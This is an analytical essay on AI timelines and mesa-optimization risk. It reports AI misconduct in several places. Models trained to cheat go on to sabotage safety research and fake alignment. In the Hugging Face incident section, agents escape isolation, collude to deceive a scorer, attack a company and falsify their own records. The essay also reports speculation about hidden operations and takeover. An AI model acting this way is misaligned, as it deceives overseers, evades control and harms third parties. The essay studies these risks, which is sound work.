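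Two later studies are more favourable to AI judges. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), AI judges agreed with people in roughly three quarters of about 60 comparisons. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts rated 50 proposals, and their scores had a correlation of 0.56. The three best AI judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average, which the paper treats as comparable. The comparison slightly favours the AI judges, because an average is less noisy than one person's scores. A third expert whose scores had a correlation of 0.56 with each of the other two experts' scores would have a correlation of about 0.63 with their average. The AI judges were therefore probably a little worse than another expert, though 50 proposals are too few to be sure.

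Bao and colleagues also trained a small model on the scientists' ratings. Given two ideas in biology, it picked the one the scientist had rated more novel 69% of the time. Reviewers of conference papers agreed with each other 61% of the time, although their task was different. A model can apparently learn some scientific taste as a pattern. But it learns what scientists like now, so it might well reject a discovery like Shechtman's crystal.

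### Dates if current methods are enough

If AI research needs only learned patterns and plenty of testing, forecasters can extend current trends without allowing for an unknown breakthrough. The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their median dates were later.

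Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. They call this milestone an automated coder. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his to mid-2030. They had revised their estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to about four. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

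A rough calculation shows what his forecast depends on. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so reaching it takes

$$\log_2\frac{2{,}000 \times 60}{70} \approx 10.7$$

doublings. At four months each, that takes until about September 2029. Kokotajlo's median was more than a year earlier, so the forecast must allow for faster growth, as would happen if AI sped up AI research.

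In November 2026 METR reported evidence of such a speedup at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. They infer that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define such a researcher, roughly, as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

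This is a large change to base on one estimate, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check whether, for example, choosing good questions is starting to slow the research. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon.

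Naam, by contrast, thinks such forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. But his evidence doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate, because it comes from OpenAI and Google, as Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. A company can also speed up its research by giving AI many short tasks, even if the AI can't manage long ones.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That date fits these forecasts, but it is a company's target and not independent evidence for them.

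### Dates if something is missing

If current systems lack some necessary kind of search, extrapolating from trends won't predict when someone will invent it. Early in 2025 Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of intelligent agents, argued that language models were impressive because predicting text is much easier than learning to plan. He thought nobody knew how to solve the harder problem. He expected reinforcement learning to make models better coding assistants, but not to let them make discoveries on their own.

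One reply was that a model trained on hard open problems would learn to set itself useful smaller problems, because it couldn't solve the hard ones otherwise. A critic objected that training can reward an ability without being able to produce it, just as evolution would presumably reward telepathy but hasn't produced it.

Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper on convex hulls, also thinks that language models can't lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion to build world models, systems that predict how a situation will change. He favours designs that use these predictions to search for actions that will achieve a goal. His position doesn't imply a date for human-level AI, and it is compatible with language models automating much of AI research first, since a system could be very good at that and still fall well short of a human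 in other ways.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median chance of AGI before 2100 was 80%, and its median date, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, was 2050. A forecaster who gave both of these answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%.

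This date isn't evidence that the experts think AI lacks a kind of search. AI could automate its own research decades before it outperformed nearly all lawyers, managers and therapists. The forecasts also concern different milestones:

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (median) |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 (median) |
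| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (median) |

### Fast AI research that stops short

AI might also speed up research into current methods without leading to general ability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out when faster AI research would keep accelerating by itself. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI algorithms, $\dot{A}$ the rate at which it improves, and $C$ the capabilities of AI systems. In their basic model, progress accelerates without any increase in researchers or computing power if

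$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. The first term covers the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. The second covers the loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms.

For example, suppose the first term is 0.3, and a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable. If AI that is 1% more capable speeds up discovery by 1%, the total is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and growth gradually slows. If it speeds up discovery by 2%, the total is 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3, and growth accelerates.

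Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that acceleration would be self-sustaining only if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. The gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so this condition isn't yet met. Over ten points, 9% gains would multiply productivity by 2.4, compared with 4 for 15% gains.

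The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and it has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's November estimate makes such an acceleration more plausible, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because companies are still adding staff and computing power, and the condition concerns what would happen if they stopped.

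Even a real acceleration might be temporary. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use one unit of computing. If AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, the total falls from 2 units to 1.01. Overall efficiency almost doubles, but further work on that process can save at most another 0.01 units. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new architectures. If new architectures need a kind of search that AI lacks, growth could slow once AI has made the easier improvements.

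They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the broad ones might lag because AI gets good at what it can practise, and AI companies have little practice material for most work outside coding. For instance, the internet contains plenty of advice about negotiation but few complete records of what negotiators did and how it turned out. Reed compares training on such advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

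Reed doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because a company can't simulate customers' preferences before the customers have revealed them. He therefore expects general superintelligence to require slow, expensive use in the real world. This argument is persuasive for business and politics but weaker for mathematics, where a proof checker can provide unlimited practice. AI researchers might invent a much better way of learning on the job, but Reed replies that they would need varied real problems to test it on. Companies already see many such problems through their customers, so this need may delay progress less than he thinks.

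Automated research could also discover the methods that replace language models, just as agents could conceivably have found the transformer by trial and error.

### Broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI question whether research is the right thing to watch, arguing that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary jobs. By their account, research and development has contributed only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. Other sources, such as better equipment and the spread of existing knowledge, contributed more.

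If they are right, AI could transform the economy without making discoveries or using a new kind of search. A system that only extended familiar patterns could still do a great deal of accounting, customer service and programming.

The 20% figure describes a period when research depended on scarce human researchers, so it may be a poor guide to a world with millions of artificial ones. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models such a world. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. Real growth can't be infinite, but the result shows how much growth depends on whether discoveries in one field speed up others and whether the extra income pays for more research.

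Erdil and Barnett also expected AI to automate many other computer-based jobs before most research, because research requires long-term planning and good judgment. One reply was that research tolerates failure unusually well, since one good idea can make up for a hundred bad ones, while a surgeon has to be right nearly every time. The AI companies' own figures suggest that their research is changing very quickly, which supports this reply, but much of what they have automated so far is coding and experiments rather than judgment.

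### Earlier predictions

Wyeth originally claimed that language models had never produced a scientific insight, but the disproof of the unit distance conjecture means that claim is no longer tenable in 2026. Another participant in the 2025 debate thought it very speculative that reasoning models would solve problems like the Riemann hypothesis.

Predictions of slow acceleration have also been inaccurate. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, well below METR's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

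But some forecasts were too fast. Greenblatt (2025) recalls in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there were reasonably strong arguments that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2.3 hours. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was still late 2029 at the start of 2026. Forecasts that move by more than a year within months, in either direction, should have wide error bars.

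LeCun's claim about human-level intelligence is still open. So is a narrower version of Wyeth's claim, that language models can't make discoveries without people to do the preparatory work, since people chose the problem in the famous mathematical cases. The same 2025 debate also raised doubts about whether AI systems can develop useful new concepts, as mathematicians did with probability. Proof checkers can't settle this, because they can confirm that a theorem is true but not that a concept will be useful. A fair test would be to let an AI system choose its own questions for several years and then check whether scientists in the field had adopted any of its concepts.

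## When mesa-optimization risk would arrive under each answer

Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 concerns when AI will be able to do transformative work. The risk of mesa-optimization depends instead on when models begin to run general-purpose search inside the network toward objectives of their own. That search could begin before, after, or at the same time as AI becomes capable of transformative work, or it might never begin.

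| What happens | Why it might happen | Warning before the danger | AI help with safety research before the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner search comes first | Training favours search even in weak models | Weak models pursue wrong objectives but do little harm | Little, because these models can't do research |
| Both come together | Research requires a system that can work toward outcomes by itself | Little | Little, because a model that can help is already dangerous |
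| The work comes first | Heuristics and outer search are enough for research | Time to prepare, but no mesa-optimizer to study | Potentially a lot |
| Inner search never comes | Direct responses always make better use of the computation | None needed for mesa-optimizers, though other dangers remain | Potentially a lot |

If inner search comes first, researchers could study how changes in training affect the objectives of weak mesa-optimizers. But they might miss the most worrying failure, in which an AI deliberately performs well in training so that developers won't modify it or notice its real goal, as Barnett and Gillen describe. An AI has to understand its own training to do this, so a weak model might behave honestly only because it can't plan the deception.

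Barnett and Gillen's view is closest to the case where both arrive together, although they describe the system's behaviour and not its internal workings. They think safety research requires new mathematics, large experiments and complicated engineering, so an AI that could speed it up thirtyfold would already be dangerous. They also expect such an AI to find sabotage much easier than useful research. It could recommend research directions it knew were useless, and because honest research also runs into dead ends, its failures wouldn't prove sabotage.

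### Using the time before inner search

If the work comes before the risk, the value of the extra time depends on how long it lasts and whether people can check what the AI produces. When Gillen later discussed this online with several critics, one cited a forecast that developers could run enough copies of a 2030 model to do 1.8 million years of human work in 2.4 months. Even if each copy were only as good as a recent graduate of a safety training programme, the copies could build on one another's results.

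Gillen replied that there were two main possibilities. If the copies can direct research, they will have their own goals, and somebody will have to persuade them to work on other people's problems. If they can only do well-defined tasks, the few people able to lead this research will have to direct them, so the speedup will be moderate.

He said he might change his mind if models stayed at the level of human researchers for more than two years, because people would have time to learn how to get good safety research out of them. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that models can finish would grow about a hundredfold in two years, so such a long plateau is unlikely unless developers deliberately slow down.

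Chen and colleagues' agents have already done some safety research by finding training methods that reduce ten known faults. This supports Gillen's critics on problems that have a benchmark, but an argument that a model will stay trustworthy as it becomes more capable is much harder to check. Redwood Research's account of working with Claude predicts that models' habit of overselling their work will harm safety research more than capabilities research, because safety research contains more work that is hard to check and companies will probably fix the commercially important problems first.

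So far, events look most like the case where transformative work arrives before mesa-optimization risk. AI has sped up parts of AI research, while researchers have found inner search only in narrow tasks. But most of those findings come from small networks, which are easier to examine, so they are weak evidence about what the largest models do internally.

### When outer search moves into the weights

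With outer search, people can read part of the goal, and an operator can change that part by editing a few lines. For example, AlphaEvolve's user writes the function that scores each program, and an agent's instructions are in its prompt. One of Gillen's critics said of an early program for automating research that if he had to locate its goal-directedness anywhere, it would be in the prompt.

The prompt, the grader and the written reasoning show only part of a system's goal. The grader can reward behaviour its author didn't intend, and the reasoning may leave out some of what influenced the answer. Still, a person who can read all three is much more likely to notice a bad plan than one who sees only the result.

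Training on the results of outer search can remove this advantage. AlphaGo Zero's developers trained its network to imitate its tree search, and developers could do the same with research agents. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before choosing an experiment. To save money, its developers train the next model to make the same choice after 500 tokens. A monitor then has a twentieth as much text to read, and the rest of the reasoning either happens inside the network or doesn't happen at all.

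Like a chess network trained to copy a searcher, the new model might have learned either heuristics or a compact search. A search would need its own representation of the goal. Vendrov wasn't sure whether AlphaZero's policy network searched. He expected that it didn't, but thought it might misgeneralize like a searcher because it had learned to imitate one. Jenner and colleagues later found look-ahead in Leela's policy network, which is trained similarly, so the possibility of inner search deserves more weight than Vendrov gave it.

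If outer search moves into the weights gradually, the risk may also arrive gradually. Developers could look for signs of it by regularly measuring how much worse a model performs without written reasoning. If that gap shrinks, as GPT-6 Astra's results suggest, it would be time for researchers to examine the network itself more closely.

### Goals that training leaves open

If a network does learn to search, developers also need to know what it is searching for. In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen argue that training can't settle this, because it gives feedback only on behaviour. Two models that behave identically in training receive the same feedback even if they have different goals. The table gives four of their examples.

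| What developers want | What the model might learn | When the difference would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Solve puzzles without hacking the program that checks them | A false belief that hacking doesn't work | The model discovers that it does |
| Make money legally | A goal of making money, plus a habit of rejecting actions that look like stealing | The model can get somebody else to break the law |
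| Run a factory well | A small desire for influence over people, because influence helped it run the factory | The model has a chance to gain much more influence |
| Solve the puzzle in the instructions | A tendency to take its goal from any text that looks like a puzzle description | The model reads such a text during a long project |

More search could make the problem worse. Suppose developers train the heuristic in an AlphaZero-style chess program to keep its bishops as far apart as possible. With a little search, the program mostly follows the heuristic. With more search, it finds and starts to play winning lines that bring the bishops together. The developers wanted a firm rule, but training produced only a preference that deeper search could override.

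Barnett and Gillen are right that good behaviour in training doesn't establish what a model's goal is. Many goals may fit the same behaviour, but training doesn't select among them at random, and it may strongly favour the intended one. Developers can also test for some of the alternatives. For example, if every door in a training maze was red, they could add a blue one. Barnett and Gillen answer that a model doing new science will consider plans unlike any that developers tested. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but it doesn't establish how likely a seriously wrong goal is.

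They also say that a single failure of this kind is enough to make an AI misaligned. That is true under their definition, which counts any difference from the intended goals or constraints, but some differences matter far more than others. A model with a slight preference for influence over factory staff would need much more ability and opportunity before it could cause a catastrophe.

### Ability and habit

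A model could be very good at pursuing goals without having one that it always pursues. One commenter told Gillen they thought high capability required only a system that can work toward many goals, depending on the context, and that a system working toward a fixed goal in every context was much more obviously dangerous. Another added that being extremely good at research doesn't seem to require the habit of optimizing the whole universe toward one goal.

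Gillen mostly accepted the distinction but thought that a system whose goals depended on context would be unstable. His example was a person who doesn't care about money on Tuesdays, so they don't pick up free money that day. On Wednesday, they will be annoyed and try to stop themselves from passing it up again. Research needs at least some long-term goals, which give a system a reason to remove shorter-term goals that interfere. Gillen expected this to produce a fixed goal eventually, but he wasn't sure when or how strong the pressure would be.

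The Tuesday example works because the same person has to live with the consequences on Wednesday. A language model that translates a program in one conversation and discusses poetry in another doesn't normally carry consequences from one to the other, so it faces little pressure to reconcile its goals. That would change if developers gave an agent a lasting memory and put it in charge of a research project for a year. A goal that distracted it in March could then delay its work in June. The pressure Gillen describes should therefore depend on how long a system works toward the same ends, not only on how capable it is.

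Another commenter doubted that a system could be extremely good at getting what people want without putting strong and lasting pressure on the world. Someone replied that a mind could have this ability and choose not to use it fully. Both designs are possible, so the disagreement is about which one training would produce. Current models work on whatever their users give them, which is some evidence for context-dependent goals, but nobody has yet left one to run its own research for years.

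### Control instead of search

Some systems pursue a goal without comparing plans. A thermostat measures the difference between the actual and desired temperatures and acts to reduce it. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* calls this control and says training might favour it, including elaborate forms with several levels. Vendrov suggests that, at the same level of capability, control is less likely than search to fail catastrophically in new situations.

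Suppose a building's temperature sensor sits in a draught and reads two degrees too low. A thermostat using that sensor will make the rooms two degrees too warm. A system that searches for the cheapest way to make the sensor read 21 degrees might put a small heater next to it and leave everyone cold. Search is more likely than a fixed rule to find a strange option that satisfies a faulty measurement.

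Vendrov offers this only as an intuition, and says that both kinds of system could be lethal if they were capable enough. The distinction also fades as search improves. He points out that an infinitely efficient search would never consider a bad option, so it would be the same as perfect control. Simple control can already be deadly. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after automatic controls responded to false sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

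Vendrov's suggestion has an unexpected consequence for outer search. He thinks an agent trained from start to finish might be safer than an AI tool that writes programs for people, because the short programs that human programmers prefer often search for whatever scores best on a simple objective. That seems doubtful when people can inspect the program and its objective, but his argument is a reason to examine the programs AI writes as well as the AI itself.

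### Training that rewards cheating

Several recent studies test what models learn when training rewards the wrong behaviour. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. The models went on to do other harmful things, such as sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. They also included hints about ways to cheat in the prompt. They then looked for misbehaviour in unrelated situations, including one where a trading assistant could benefit by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. Only the models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in these situations.

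The result changed when the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this case. Those models also learned to cheat, but they scored about the same on the misalignment tests as models that hadn't learned to cheat. This directly supports Barnett and Gillen's claim about underdetermined goals, because training rewarded the same cheating in both cases, yet the models learned different things from it. Such prompts may not always work, since an earlier replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from them in the models it tested.

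Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's beliefs before the training began by having it read about 56,000 invented documents that presented this kind of cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged in a debate. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that hadn't read the documents. So asking a model what it believes may give very little warning of how later training will change it.

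An inner search isn't needed to explain these harms. In human writing, people who cheat often do other bad things, and a model that learns to cheat may continue in the role of that sort of person. Jose and Stastny similarly attribute the effect to an existing association between cheating and misalignment. They also cite research that found features inside models that correspond to a misaligned persona and control this kind of generalization. On this explanation, the harm would come from interpolation.

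### Coherent and scattered errors

A mesa-optimizer with a stable objective should make consistent mistakes, in the sense that its actions keep leading toward the same wrong outcome. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent models' mistakes are. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question or task and divided its error into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same on average, and variance is the part that changes between runs. Their measure of incoherence is

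$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}.$$

A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors are entirely inconsistent scores 1.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because when they split the answers to each science question at the median length, the longer answers were more incoherent but about equally accurate. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time.

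Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If an old model has a squared bias of 0.15 and a variance of 0.05, and a new one has 0.01 and 0.03, incoherence rises from 25% to 75%. A consistent error also doesn't have to come from a goal. A model that always picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has probably just learned a false fact.

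In an experiment closer to mesa-optimization, researchers trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. As the transformers grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right objective before they could reliably pursue it over many steps. If the same holds for language models, a model might acquire an objective well before it could pursue it over a long project, which would give some warning. But these transformers wrote out every step and had a correct optimizer to copy, so the experiment doesn't show how an inner search would develop by itself.

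Hägele and colleagues also argue that training shouldn't be expected to produce an optimizer without considerable effort, because optimizers are vanishingly rare among all possible systems of this kind. This argument is weak because training doesn't sample networks at random. It produces networks that can translate French, which are also vanishingly rare. A system also doesn't have to be a perfect optimizer to be dangerous.

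Hägele and colleagues acknowledge their study's most important limit. They believe their tasks had no serious mismatch between what the training rewarded and what people wanted. Where such a mismatch exists, they worry that consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve. We can therefore learn little from their results about models that were rewarded for cheating during training.

### The Hugging Face incident

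In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

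Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers anyway, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they set up large joint projects to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They also tried to falsify records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

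Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, adds that agents often helped one another without any benefit to their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that put their own success at risk. This doesn't fit the simple view that each agent wanted only its own passing score. The agents may have adopted a shared goal or followed patterns of teamwork learned from human writing. Redwood Research's account of Claude's more ordinary misbehaviour similarly describes a jumble of motives that had done well in training.

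The incident is strong evidence that AI systems can pursue a harmful goal over several days. It also shows a problem with measuring coherence by averaging over runs. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never joined the message board. The agents that did join tried many different approaches, but most of the work on the board came to serve the single purpose of fooling the scorer.

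But the incident isn't evidence of inner search. The agents proposed plans in writing, divided up the work, ran experiments and shared the results, all of which is outer search. Each agent might have been following learned habits at every step, such as trying another approach after a failure or asking another agent for help. Their goal also has a simpler explanation than a search process with its own objective. Training that rewards a model for passing automatic tests can't easily distinguish a model that tries to do the task from one that tries to pass the test.

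Investigators would have to look beyond the transcripts to find the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to check whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the causes. That could take weeks or months. Even then, researchers would have to examine the network's activations to learn whether it had compared plans internally.

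The agents' written reasoning and messages gave the investigators an unusually clear view of their motives. Cotra doubts that the next such warning will be as clear. These agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people, though she thinks they could easily have hidden. She expects that within about six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that this could eventually lead to a takeover. This is her personal judgement, and the incident doesn't establish the timeline. Attempts to fix visible misbehaviour could also make warnings rarer. According to the Redwood Research account, a company that selects models for good behaviour in ordinary use might end up selecting ones that cheat only where nobody will notice.

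Proof that these agents had no inner search wouldn't have protected Hugging Face. A model can tamper with a test without comparing alternatives if it has learned that tampering often raises its score, and a group of such models can compare alternatives in their messages. Developers therefore have to limit what agents can access and check what they do, whether or not anyone finds a search process in the weights.
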